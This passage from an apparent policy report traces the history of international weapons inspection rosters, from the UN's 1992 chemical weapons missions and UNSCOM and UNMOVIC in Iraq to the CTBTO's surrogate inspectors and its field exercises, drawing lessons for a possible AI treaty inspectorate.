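Persson and Thompson had already investigated the incident at Mozambique's request. The team presented this as useful experience, which it was, because both had material from much closer to the event. But it meant that two of the team's three members had already reported on the case to one of the parties. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later noted, in a passage that SABC hosts online, that only the British scientist's report had expressed a belief that the soldiers were exposed to a chemical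 agent. If that scientist was Thompson, he joined the UN team having already given a written, possibly published, opinion on the question it had to answer. A conflict-of-interest check would have revealed this. Thompson signed the team's unanimous conclusions, so his earlier view does not seem to have decided the outcome.

The team's conclusions were cautious. The symptoms fitted both severe heat stress and an agent resembling atropine, a drug that dilates the pupils, dries the mouth and in high doses causes delirium. A single round would have been an odd way to mount a chemical attack, but the team could not rule it out. Some people suspected South African forces rather than RENAMO. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard an allegation that South Africans had launched the attack as a training exercise, but its investigators could not establish whether this was true.

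The physical evidence might have settled the matter in January, but by late March the team had to rely on two soldiers to point out the site, which was further south than expected. Two team members visited it with two people from a British team that Mozambique had invited to do the sampling. Reports of enemy activity limited the visit to about an hour and a half, and they brought back 21 samples of soil, vegetation and military equipment.

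The samples went to Britain's establishment at Porton Down, which shared them with the Swedish and Swiss laboratories. All three laboratories analysed them, which left none in reserve, and each belonged to the same defence establishment as one of the experts. Using three laboratories reduced the risk of a shared mistake, but a sceptic could fairly have asked for one whose staff had no colleague on the team.

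None of them found a chemical weapons agent. Porton Down did find an insecticide in a control sample from the garden of the British embassy in Maputo, which suggests that its method could detect an unusual substance. The negative results are therefore some evidence that the soil contained no agent in March. They are much weaker evidence about January, because an agent could have broken down in the meantime or the team could have sampled the wrong patch of bush.

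The experts had signed their report on 1 April, nine days after arriving and before any analysis was available. In it, they warned that the delay might have made traces of an agent impossible to detect. The Secretary-General sent the report to the Security Council with the laboratory results on 12 June, 137 days after Mozambique's request, and said the casualties were "not entirely explicable" by the weapons previously used in the conflict. Nobody could determine whether a chemical weapon had been used.

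### Azerbaijan, 1992

The second mission moved much faster. In June 1992 Azerbaijan accused Armenia of using chemical weapons in the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia denied it and asked for a fact-finding mission itself, so both sides wanted an investigation. The UN announced the team on 2 July in *Secretary-General to send chemical weapons investigation team to Azerbaijan and Armenia* (1992). The visit began on 4 July, according to Kasbarian's *UN Experts Find No Evidence of Chemical Weapons use by Armenia* (*Armenian Weekly*, 1992).

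The team arrived two days after the announcement, which is close to what the guidelines envisage, although the Secretary-General may have made his decision earlier. It again included experts from Sweden and Switzerland, with a third from Belgium and two UN disarmament officials. The UN had sent a mission to Mozambique in March, so it presumably knew which experts to contact. But agreement between the two governments probably did more to speed the mission, because it removed the argument about access.

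The experts spent five days in Azerbaijan. They visited the areas of Fizuli and Kubatli, met people presented as casualties, went to hospitals in Baku and examined weapon fragments. They found that every event Azerbaijan had offered as a sign of chemical weapons could readily have had another cause. The ground also did not look as it would after a chemical attack.

Kasbarian reported that the experts had concluded Armenians had not used chemical weapons. According to the United Nations yearbook, they determined only that nobody had presented them with evidence of use. Azerbaijan, as host and accuser, had strong reason to show the team its best evidence, so if that evidence was unconvincing, the accusation was probably false. But five days of examining what one side chose to present could not prove that no attack had happened anywhere along the front.

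## Seconded inspectors in Iraq and the trained UN roster that replaced them, 1991 to 2007

When three experts went to Mozambique for the Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1992, the UN already had a much larger inspection under way in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council had set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time, backed by sanctions and the threat of force.

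### Borrowed experts

UNSCOM began without staff or an approved budget, and many of those involved expected it to finish within about a year. It therefore relied on governments, which lent and paid almost all its headquarters staff and lent inspectors one mission at a time, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by inspectors from UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. The first team reached Iraq within two months.

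In the early years many countries sent UNSCOM their best people. It needed them because few people have produced chemical or biological agents in bulk or loaded them into weapons, and those few come from a handful of states. The teams supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and found enough evidence of a biological programme to make Iraq admit to parts of it.

UNSCOM's chief inspectors had only three days' training, in Bahrain, and everyone else learned on the job. An inspector who knew a factory was often unavailable for the next visit, so a replacement had to learn about the site and its staff from scratch. Over time, governments began to send less experienced people. UNSCOM also depended on governments for equipment, including helicopters, satellite images and a U-2 surveillance aircraft from the United States.

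### What intelligence services got out of the inspections

Iraqi officials were hiding material and warning sites that inspectors were coming. In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working for UNSCOM, asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners that inspectors could carry. UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved their use in 1996.

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes what followed, based on accounts from American and UN officials. Inspectors recorded coded radio traffic from the security units that protected both Saddam Hussein and his weapons, and analysts in Israel, Britain and the United States deciphered it. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that relayed the traffic to its National Security Agency. Washington gave the parts it judged relevant to disarmament to Ekeus's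 successor, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest.

The US government confirmed the operation in January 1999. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials called the extra intelligence a by-product of the inspections and denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam. Their argument was reasonable, since UNSCOM had asked for help and Ekeus had told Security Council members in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also mean tracking Saddam. However, UNSCOM could not check what Washington was withholding, and its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect raw intercepts at the agency's headquarters.

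Other claims were never as well established. Newspapers reported that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. American officials told Lippman and Gellman that the material had been of little use against the Iraqi government.

In March 1999 the *Washington Post* made a more serious allegation, that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept military communications that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this allegation from the confirmed operation. Ekeus, Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation, and the White House refused to comment on whether it had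 withheld information from UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that press accounts also differed on who had planted which devices. One newspaper reported that a single CIA spy had set up a device in Baghdad, while *Time* reported that several military intelligence operatives had planted bugs throughout 1998.

Within a month of bombing Iraq, the United States had admitted using a UN inspection to eavesdrop on the Iraqi president's security forces. Iraq had already banned inspections the previous August, and the remaining UNSCOM staff had left just before the air strikes. The disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were collecting intelligence, and it could now cite American officials in support. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished.

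### UN contracts and compulsory training

A Security Council panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reported on 27 March 1999. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the International Atomic Energy Agency. The panel called for a body with "a clear United Nations identity", with more staff on the UN payroll, fewer lent free of charge, and a roster of specialists for temporary work.

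In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a former head of the atomic energy agency. Blix's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) put most staff under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars UN employees from seeking or accepting instructions from any government and bars governments from trying to influence them. Roster members received short-term UN contracts when UNMOVIC called them. UNMOVIC could take experts on free loan only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

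Under the plan, every chief inspector came from the headquarters staff and reported to the director of planning and operations, who reported to Blix, who was responsible to the Security Council. Governments could pass intelligence only to Blix or to one designated office, and UNMOVIC gave none in return. UNMOVIC later conceded that this rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing what they knew.

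UNMOVIC hired its staff directly, and governments had less control over its recruitment than they do with the Secretary-General's roster. It did not have to tell the British government about the Britons it hired. Hansard (2002) records a British minister telling Parliament that seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware".

Candidates had to complete UNMOVIC's training before they could join its roster. The basic course covered banned weapons, civilian technology with military uses, sampling, safety and Iraqi cultural sensitivities. The sixth course ran for nearly five weeks, from 7 October to 8 November 2002, and took 54 people to Austria, Germany and Sweden, according to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). The seventh, early in 2003, lasted three weeks. Some roster members took further courses, such as two weeks of practical chemical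 inspection in Beijing.

By the end of November 2002 the roster held 267 experts, including some support staff, while headquarters had 73 professional staff of 29 nationalities. By February 2003 UNMOVIC had trained 380 people of 55 nationalities, 49 of them from headquarters, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003).

### The return to Iraq

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for more than two years, then gave way in September 2002 as the United States prepared for war.

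| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2002 | Iraq agrees to readmit inspectors |
| 8 November | The Security Council strengthens their powers and sets a 45-day deadline for inspections to resume |
| 18 November | Blix arrives in Baghdad with an advance team of about 30 |
| 25 November | The first 11 UNMOVIC inspectors arrive, all from headquarters |
| 27 November | Inspections resume |
| Late December | UNMOVIC has 99 experts in Iraq |
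| Late February 2003 | UNMOVIC has 84 inspectors in Iraq during a rotation, among 202 staff from 60 countries |

Inspections resumed 19 days after the Security Council's resolution, and about a month later UN News (2002) reported 99 UNMOVIC experts in Iraq. This deployment was much faster than that of the Mozambique mission of 1992. Even if all 99 had come from the roster, they would have made up little more than a third of it, leaving the rest to cover refusals and rotation.

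UNMOVIC also had advantages that most investigations lack. Iraq's long refusal to admit inspectors gave the commission time to recruit and train people and write procedures, and a share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for this work. Under threat of invasion, Iraq then let inspectors into nearly every site promptly. A roster with no income of its own would be unlikely to do as well when investigating a sudden allegation in a reluctant host country.

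The roster also relied on the permanent staff, who planned the inspections, kept the records and supplied every chief inspector, but there were too few of them. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left in March 2003, while staff at its headquarters were also writing detailed reports for the Security Council. UNMOVIC described a "tug of war" over experienced people between field operations and analysis. Adding names to the roster would not have quickly resolved this.

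One of UNMOVIC's tasks resembled the capability findings that an AI agreement might need. Iraq had declared a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, on 7 December 2002, and UNMOVIC had to decide whether it broke the 150-kilometre limit. Its staff assessed the design, and on 10 and 11 February 2003 it also consulted specialists from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States. The specialists concluded that every version was inherently capable of exceeding the limit, and on 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles.

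The decision took 76 days, even though Iraq had declared the missile and Iraq's own data showed test flights beyond the limit. The specialists could not judge a second missile, the Al Fatah, until Iraq clarified its figures, and UNMOVIC had still not decided when the inspectors left. UNMOVIC had the experts it needed on the Al Fatah but lacked reliable data from Iraq. A missile's range is also much easier to define and measure than most of the AI abilities that a treaty might restrict.

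### Secondment or UN employment

The best argument for secondment is that weapons expertise is scarce. Governments that once had weapons programmes employ many of the experts and can lend them quickly and free of charge. UNSCOM probably could not have recruited a comparable team on the open market in 1991.

UNMOVIC gave more weight to geographical spread than UNSCOM had, and some experience was lost in the changeover. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete for the new posts. Neither body found enough missile engineers, munitions specialists or people who knew industrial fermenters, though UNMOVIC thought its roster helped because it could look there for particular skills.

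UNMOVIC still considered UN contracts the better option. However good seconded experts are, others will suspect that they are loyal first to their own governments. The chairman could also decline to renew the contracts of poor performers, and the mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. UNMOVIC was assessing its own system, but it was candid in its retrospective about many of its failures, including lost documents and unusable photographs. The advantage of secondment also shrank as governments stopped sending their best people.

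Who employed the inspectors probably mattered less than the UNSCOM scandal suggests. UNSCOM's own chairman approved the original eavesdropping. The United States later controlled the results because it owned the equipment and did the decoding, and it could have controlled them even if every inspector had been on the UN payroll. UNMOVIC's decisions to buy its own equipment and commercial satellite images, and to screen samples in its own Baghdad laboratory, may have protected its independence as much as its employment contracts did. An AI inspectorate with testers on loan from national institutes would likewise need to ask who owned the testing tools and who could see the results.

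An expert on a short contract also has a career to return to, often in a government laboratory. Members of UNMOVIC's advisory board, the College of Commissioners, served in their individual capacities, but some still voiced national concerns.

Suspicion of the United States continued under the new rules. In a statement from the Institute for Public Accuracy, Susan Wright, who had written about the "hijacking" of UNSCOM, warned that the same could happen again. She cited Blix's figure of 30 American inspectors, more than from any other country. A letter released by the U.S. Department of Defense shows that American officials accepted the inspection's UN character but suggested that seconding serving military personnel could supply more Americans.

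UNMOVIC's findings suggest that it resisted such pressure. Washington had justified the war by claiming that Iraq had active weapons programmes. According to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), Blix told the Security Council in June 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of any. He added that unaccounted-for weapons did not necessarily exist. American investigators later searched the country and found no stockpiles.

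### What happened to the roster

The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March 2003, the day before the invasion, and never sent them back. Most roster members said later that year that they were still interested and available, according to UN News' *Iraq*. But UNMOVIC had no inspections to offer them, and its permanent staff began to leave. The number of professional staff at headquarters fell from 75 in February 2003 to 51 by the time of a later UN News report, in which the College of Commissioners warned that experts "once dispersed, were difficult to reassemble at short notice".

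Blix and others tried to preserve UNMOVIC's capacity. In his last briefing, Blix argued that its expertise would be particularly useful for biological weapons and missiles, which no international body was responsible for verifying. An article in the Acronym Institute's journal urged the Security Council to create a permanent commission based on the experience in Iraq. Otherwise, it predicted, the Secretary-General would have to investigate alleged biological attacks with hastily assembled, unevenly trained inspectors who had never worked together. In 2006, an independent commission that Blix chaired proposed a cheaper version, a small technical unit under the Security Council that could call on a network of trained inspectors and laboratories.

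The Council adopted none of these proposals. On 29 June 2007 it ended UNMOVIC's mandate with resolution 1762, which provided for the archives, property and remaining money but did not mention the roster. After that, nobody was responsible for refreshing the inspectors' training or checking who could travel. To investigate an alleged biological attack, the UN still had the Secretary-General's roster, which experts could join without training.

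## The nuclear test-ban treaty's inspector roster, 1996 to 2026

While UNMOVIC's inspectors were dispersing, the CTBTO in Vienna was training inspectors for a treaty that had not taken effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It takes effect only after 44 listed countries ratify it, and nine had not done so as of October 2026, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). Until then, the CTBTO, formally still a preparatory commission, runs a monitoring network and prepares for inspections that no government can yet request.

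The treaty's monitoring network, planned to have 337 stations and laboratories, detects tremors, sound waves and radioactive material. A tremor may come from an earthquake, however, and radioactive gas may come from a factory that makes medical isotopes. Inspectors would search the ground for evidence that settles whether a nuclear explosion took place.

### Why the inspectors are on call

The treaty provides for inspectors on call rather than on staff because inspections are likely to be rare, as Mackby explained in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015). She had been secretary of the treaty negotiations.

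Stations provide continuous monitoring, and a team travels only when a government asks for an inspection. Full-time geophysicists and radiochemists might wait years for an inspection and fall behind colleagues working elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, can keep full-time inspectors busy with routine visits.

The roster still relies on the CTBTO's permanent staff, who keep the equipment, run the training and can become inspectors. They were to make up about a third of the participants in the 2026 field exercise, according to a provisional breakdown in Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*.

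The CTBTO calls the people it has trained "surrogate inspectors" because governments can nominate people for the official list of inspectors only once the treaty is in force. The surrogates have no legal right to inspect anyone, and governments could nominate different people when the list opens.

### Who gets onto the list, and who can object

Part II of the treaty's Protocol, printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), sets out the procedure for nominating inspectors. Each government has 30 days after the treaty takes effect to nominate inspectors and assistants, such as interpreters and aircrew, giving their ranks, qualifications and professional experience. The Director-General, who would head the organisation, nominates members of staff. The secretariat sends the names to every member state within 60 days of the treaty taking effect.

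A state then has 30 days from acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it in writing, and it need not give a reason. Anyone it does not reject by then is considered accepted. A rejection applies only to places under the objecting state's control. For example, a Greek seismologist rejected by Turkey could still take part in an inspection in Brazil.

States can also object later to someone they have accepted, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the secretariat receives it. Once a state has been notified of an inspection, it may not seek to remove anyone named in the team. *On-Site Inspections*, a US analysis of the Protocol hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that this rule prevents a state from using objections to delay or block the inspection. An accused government learns of the request some days before the formal notification and might try to object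 in between, but the objection would take effect too late because the team must arrive within six days of the request.

A government planning a secret test could object to inspectors much earlier and remove the specialists it most feared. The Protocol has only a general safeguard against this. Each state must accept enough inspectors for a team to be available, and the Director-General can refer a shortage to the 51-member Executive Council.

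FAS points out that a government can also remove an expert it nominated by declaring that the person can no longer do the job. The ban on late objections applies only to the state facing inspection, so an ally of that state could presumably withdraw its own experts when the team needed them.

No national of the requesting state or the inspected state may join the team. According to FAS, this rule is meant to make inspections objective and avoid any appearance of favouritism. Nationals of close allies may still serve. The rule could also deprive the team of expertise, since few countries have tested nuclear weapons. If the United States requested an inspection of China, for example, the team could not include specialists from either country.

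The requesting state may instead propose an observer, who can be one of its own nationals and can be on the inspector list. The observer can make recommendations to the team and stay in touch with the requesting state's embassy. The inspected state may refuse the observer, but the inspection report must record the refusal.

Each state must issue visas within 48 hours of an inspector's application, or immediately when the team arrives. This duty begins once the state has accepted the list, so inspectors could in principle hold visas before anyone has made an accusation. Inspectors also receive immunities similar to those of diplomats.

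These rules go further than the Secretary-General's guidelines, but they expose inspectors more, because every member state would receive each inspector's name, nationality and date of birth. A hostile government would have years to research the people who might inspect it.

### From request to arrival

A government must base its inspection request on data from the monitoring network, technical information from its own systems, or both, so a defector's story alone would not be enough. The Executive Council can penalise a frivolous or abusive request, for example by making the requesting state pay for the preparations.

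| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | The Executive Council and the Director-General receive the request |
| Within 6 hours | The Director-General informs the accused state |
| Within 72 hours of being asked | The accused state gives its explanation |
| Within 96 hours of the request | The Council votes; approval needs 30 votes |
| At least 24 hours before arrival | The Director-General notifies the state and names the team |
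| Within 6 days of the request | The team reaches the point of entry |
| Within 72 hours of arrival | Inspection begins |
| Up to 25 days after approval | Initial phase, ending with a progress report |
| Up to 60 days after approval | Continuation phase |
| Up to 130 days after approval | Extension, if a majority of the Council agrees |

The six days run from the request rather than the vote. If the Council takes its full 96 hours, the team has two days left to arrive, so the secretariat has to call up experts and arrange travel before it knows whether the inspection will go ahead. The treaty requires it to start preparing as soon as the request is in order. The schedule is about as demanding as the Secretary-General's 48-hour dispatch target, but it would be a legal obligation rather than a recommendation.

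Even if everyone meets the deadlines, inspectors may not start work until nine days after the request. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions produce, decays by half every 5.24 days. Less than a third of the gas present at the time of the request would remain nine days later, and some would have decayed before the request. Aftershocks from the collapsing underground cavity also die away quickly. Argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days, stays detectable for longer.

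The vote is probably the procedure's weakest point. Twenty-two Council members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining, whereas the Secretary-General needs no vote. The accuser and the accused can take part in the discussion but cannot vote. An inspection is harder to stop once the team is at work, because it continues beyond the initial phase unless a majority of the whole Council votes to end it.

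Unlike the Secretary-General's investigators, an approved team has a legal right of entry. No more than 40 team members may be in the country at once, except during drilling, and they may search up to 1,000 square kilometres.

In the initial phase, inspectors can look for craters and other disturbances, take photographs, measure radiation, collect samples and listen for aftershocks. In the continuation phase, they can add more intrusive methods, such as mapping the magnetic field or using ground-penetrating radar to find tunnels and buried equipment. Drilling for radioactive samples requires a separate majority vote of the Council.

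The host can still protect secrets. It may cover equipment, limit what instruments measure and declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometres each. These sites may total up to 50 square kilometres, or 5 per cent of the largest permitted inspection area. Inspectors may work up to the sites' boundaries and request entry for specific tasks if they cannot answer the question from outside. The host has the final say on access, but may not use this right to hide a violation.

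The inspection team reports facts and can attach differing observations by individual inspectors. The inspected state sees the draft report and has 48 hours to comment. As Mackby notes, the member states then judge what the facts mean. The experts therefore don't have to accuse a government of breaking the treaty, but member states could decline to act on strong evidence.

### Training before listing

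The CTBTO treats a nomination only as an application for training. It began developing its training programme in early 1997 and has completed three training cycles, producing a roster of about 170 surrogate inspectors, according to CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training*. Inspectors stay on the roster as long as their governments support them, they refresh their skills and they remain physically fit.

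The CTBTO's *Information and guidance for candidates for the 3rd OSI training cycle* invited governments to nominate people by May 2016 for 50 new places. Each nomination had to arrive in a diplomatic note confirming the government's support, with a form in which the candidate committed to being available for the whole cycle. Candidates needed relevant expertise, field experience and good English, and the CTBTO also considered gender balance and geographical spread. Those selected then had to provide medical evidence that they were fit for work in difficult terrain and climates.

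The plan was for about three and a half years of training from October 2016, in three blocks:

- **Introduction, 5 weeks:** a general course, then health and safety, visual observation and radiation techniques, and rapid deployment.
- **Advanced training, up to about 6 weeks per person:** a three-week course for everyone and technical courses that depended on each person's speciality.
- **Leadership and fieldwork, 3 weeks:** a week on leadership and personal skills, and a two-week field exercise.

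Trainees also studied online before each course. No trainee had to attend for more than 15 weeks in total, spread over several years, which employers could probably tolerate. Fifteen weeks is still far longer than UNMOVIC's basic course. The cycle ended in 2021, at least a year later than planned, presumably because the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted it.

The CTBTO has since replaced separate cycles with a continuous Linear Training Programme. Regional introductory courses, held every two years, allow new people to join partway through, so a vacancy can be filled without waiting for a new cycle. CTBTO's *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme* describes the programme's first courses, held in Austria in late 2023. All 77 new trainees, from 37 countries, attended a health and safety course.

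All trainees begin with the same cross-training. In the introductory course, they learned to navigate, operate radios, measure radiation and take environmental samples. They negotiated with course staff who played officials of an inspected state, then planned and carried out a short field mission. In the safety course, they practised helicopter procedures in a simulator and learned to recognise mines and put on protective clothing. They used a powder that glows under ultraviolet light to check how well they had avoided contamination.

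After two further general courses, trainees specialise according to their expertise and the role they would have on a team. Starting with general training makes sense for a team of 40 people who may hardly know each other. A seismologist has to understand why a colleague's sample needs an unbroken record of custody, and everyone has to know what the host state is allowed to refuse.

Between courses, the surrogates study online. Gonzalez, Solomons and Wangari's *Enhancing On-Site Inspection Training through Online and Computer-Based Training* describes more than 35 modules of 60 to 90 minutes each, short videos, virtual tours and two-to-four-week courses on the inspection software. The CTBTO checks each person's progress once a year. Anyone who is behind is listed as "pending refresher" and returns to full roster status by completing the assignments.

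### What long gaps do to skill

A roster loses members as people retire, change jobs or become less fit. The third cycle offered 50 places over about five years, enough to replace ten people a year, or about 6 per cent of a roster of 170. If 10 per cent left each year, the roster would lose about 70 people in that time. Continuous recruitment should help, but only if governments keep nominating people and employers keep releasing them.

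The total of 170 also overstates the choice available for any one inspection. There are about four people for each place on a full team, but a magnetic-mapping specialist cannot replace a radiochemist. The Director-General would have to exclude nationals of both parties and anyone the inspected state had rejected, then find out who could leave within days. A few refusals in one speciality could leave the team short even if dozens of people in other specialities were available.

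Surrogates retain some skills through long gaps because they use them in their regular jobs, as a seismologist does every week. Few jobs, however, involve working in a team of 40 to search for a hidden nuclear test while officials try to restrict the search. The annual refresher helps people remember rules and software, but according to Gonzalez and colleagues, passing it confirms that a person is ready for hands-on training, which is a lower standard than being ready to deploy. Trainees rated the online tools an encouraging 4.65 out of 5 on average, but this measures their opinion of the tools, not how they would perform in the field.

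Full-scale field exercises are the best opportunity to practise all parts of an inspection together, and the CTBTO has held only three. Four young researchers in a CTBTO fellowship collection (2026) argue that holding exercises regularly matters as much as making them sophisticated, and they recommend frequent smaller ones so that inspectors keep their expertise. They also point out that the schedule is fragile. Sri Lanka had agreed to host the third exercise but withdrew in early 2025, when a new government prioritised domestic problems.

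The CTBTO runs smaller exercises between the large ones. From 2009 it practised particular methods in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan, according to Arms Control Today's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*. Before the Namibia exercise, it held field activities from 2022 to 2025, including a larger exercise in Hungary in 2024, according to New Era's *Namibia to support global nuclear test verification efforts*. These activities give some surrogates recent practice, but they cannot fully replace weeks of work with a complete team.

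### Kazakhstan, 2008

The first full exercise ran from 1 to 25 September 2008 at Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet nuclear test site. In the scenario, no nuclear explosion had taken place, so the inspectors had to investigate a state that was complying with the treaty. The inspection team had 49 members, with no more than 40 on the site at a time, and nearly 200 people took part in all. The exercise cost about $6 million.

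The site was still radioactive from past tests, so inspectors could work in the field for at most six hours a day and had to go through decontamination afterwards. Bad weather delayed the first flight over the area by several days, according to research in the CTBTO's collection that drew on a report written at the time. The area had no proper roads, and problems with diesel fuel cut off the base camp's electricity.

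The inspectors also had a useful argument with the people playing the host state. The host tried to limit their access outside a restricted site, where the treaty gives them the right to work, and told them to "take it or leave it". They compromised after the CTBTO's leadership joined the talks. In a real inspection, the team would have lost evidence each day the argument continued.

Accounts differ on whether the team tested eight or ten of the treaty's 17 techniques. Summers and Bramnik, who work in the CTBTO's inspection division, report that it fully exercised only four, including photography and listening for aftershocks, and partly exercised several others. It did not measure radioactive xenon, and argon-37 featured only in a demonstration. These gases are among the best evidence that an underground explosion was nuclear, so the exercise was a much better test of searching an area than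 of proving a violation.

### Jordan, 2014

The second exercise, held beside the Dead Sea from 3 November to 9 December 2014, was much more ambitious. Mackby, who attended as a technical observer, describes the scenario as a dispute between two fictional countries, Alluvia and Maridia. On 28 October, monitoring stations detected a magnitude 4 tremor in Maridia, followed by xenon-133. Alluvia requested an inspection, but Maridia insisted that the tremor was an earthquake and that the xenon came from a medical isotope plant.

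Specialists from seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had designed the scenario in secret. A task force set up two years earlier had studied 150 possible locations. The designers set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them.

The 40 inspectors began with an area of 1,000 square kilometres. They flew over it, studied satellite images and set up 18 stations to detect aftershocks. By 20 November they had marked 29 places of interest, which they then narrowed to two. One had a locked door in a hillside that might have led to a tunnel. The other was an old quarry with cracked buildings, freshly ploughed land beside it and a pipe with wires coming out of it.

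Maridia's players declared the quarry a restricted site as soon as the inspectors showed interest in it, and delayed the machines the team needed to sample underground gas. When an inspector touched a pipe and its broken cap came off in his hand, Maridia's representative threatened to bar him from the site for not asking permission.

The machines arrived on 26 November. Soil gas from the quarry contained two forms of xenon and argon-37, which one expert thought could be strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. The inspectors also found iodine-131, which a nuclear explosion can also produce, but Maridia blamed a spill from a groundwater study. When the two sides exchanged preliminary findings on 6 December, Maridia still denied everything. Experts privately thought the findings pointed to a nuclear test, as the designers had intended them to.

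The team used 15 of the 17 techniques, all except drilling and resonance seismometry, a way of finding underground cavities. It depended on support from member states for several of the 15. The CTBTO spent about $10 million on the exercise, and the European Union and ten countries contributed another $10 million in money, equipment and services.

In a preliminary assessment, John Walker, who led the evaluation, told the news agency IPS that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and clearly improved on the earlier one in Kazakhstan. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who helped write the scenario, also saw great progress but wanted the team to upload and process information faster.

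Experts at the exercise told Mackby about more serious flaws. Some inspectors had missed obvious signs. The team had underestimated travel times and visited places that a better review of its data might have ruled out. It collected too few samples and took longer than expected to find the iodine-131, which has a half-life of about eight days. A camera and some radiation detectors failed, and the experts thought the CTBTO should have run its stored equipment more often.

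Several of these mistakes are to be expected from capable specialists who seldom work as a team. According to CTBTO's collection, the head of the team controlling the scenario thought more preparatory exercises would have helped the inspectors. Training would not have solved some other problems. Rodents chewed through cables almost daily and destroyed some data, and the team had to get landowners' permission to install equipment.

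### Namibia, 2026

The CTBTO scheduled its third full exercise for 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo region, with about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The inspectors were based in the coastal town of Swakopmund. By mid-October they were searching about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026), which put the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars.

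The exercise again simulated a suspected secret test, using artificial data rather than radioactive material or explosions. Namib Times reports that the area includes desert, dry riverbeds, mines and soil naturally rich in uranium. The uranium makes the search more realistic, because inspectors have to distinguish background radiation from traces of an explosion. The lack of real explosions probably makes the exercise less realistic than the one in Jordan for the people listening for aftershocks.

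A stated aim of the exercise was to check that the CTBTO had maintained its existing abilities, which was sensible after a 12-year gap. The CTBTO also wanted to test what it had developed since 2015. Summers and Bramnik list 14 of the 17 techniques as fully available for the exercise, including xenon measurement. Drilling remained largely a concept, and the equipment for resonance seismometry could collect data but not process it. Argon-37 samples could go to an outside laboratory, but the CTBTO was still developing its own way to analyse them in the field. The team in Jordan in 2014 had a portable argon laboratory, so the CTBTO may have had less equipment on site this time.

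| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | No nuclear explosion | Secret nuclear explosion | Suspected secret explosion |
| Participants | Nearly 200 | About 200 | About 250 |
| Techniques | 8 to 10 used, several only in part | 15 used, some only in part | 14 fully available |
| Main difficulties | Weather, roads, power and a dispute over access | Missed signs, too few samples and faulty equipment | Evaluation to come |

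A full assessment of Namibia will probably take until well into 2027. After Jordan, the CTBTO planned evaluation workshops for the following April and June and an action plan for the end of that year. The most informative results will be whether inspectors again missed visible clues or took too few samples, because those problems would suggest that the newer training had not prepared them well enough for the field.

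### The limits of scheduled exercises

No government can request a real inspection until the treaty is in force. The monitoring stations detected North Korea's nuclear tests in 2009 and 2013, but the CTBTO could not send a team to either site. Everything known about how well its roster works therefore comes from training and exercises.

Organisers plan these exercises years ahead, so employers can arrange cover and the secretariat can choose people who are free. The CTBTO sent some of the equipment to Namibia by sea, which would be far too slow for a real inspection with a six-day deadline. For the Jordan exercise, the team packed and dispatched its equipment within six days, which was a better test of logistics, but it had months to prepare.

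The hosts also wanted the exercise to succeed. Jordan's government provided gendarmes to accompany the convoys, and one leading member of the Maridian team came from the American laboratory that had developed the inspectors' soil-gas sampling system. The hosts acted out obstruction convincingly at the quarry, but a government hiding a nuclear test might accept far more damage to its reputation to keep inspectors out.

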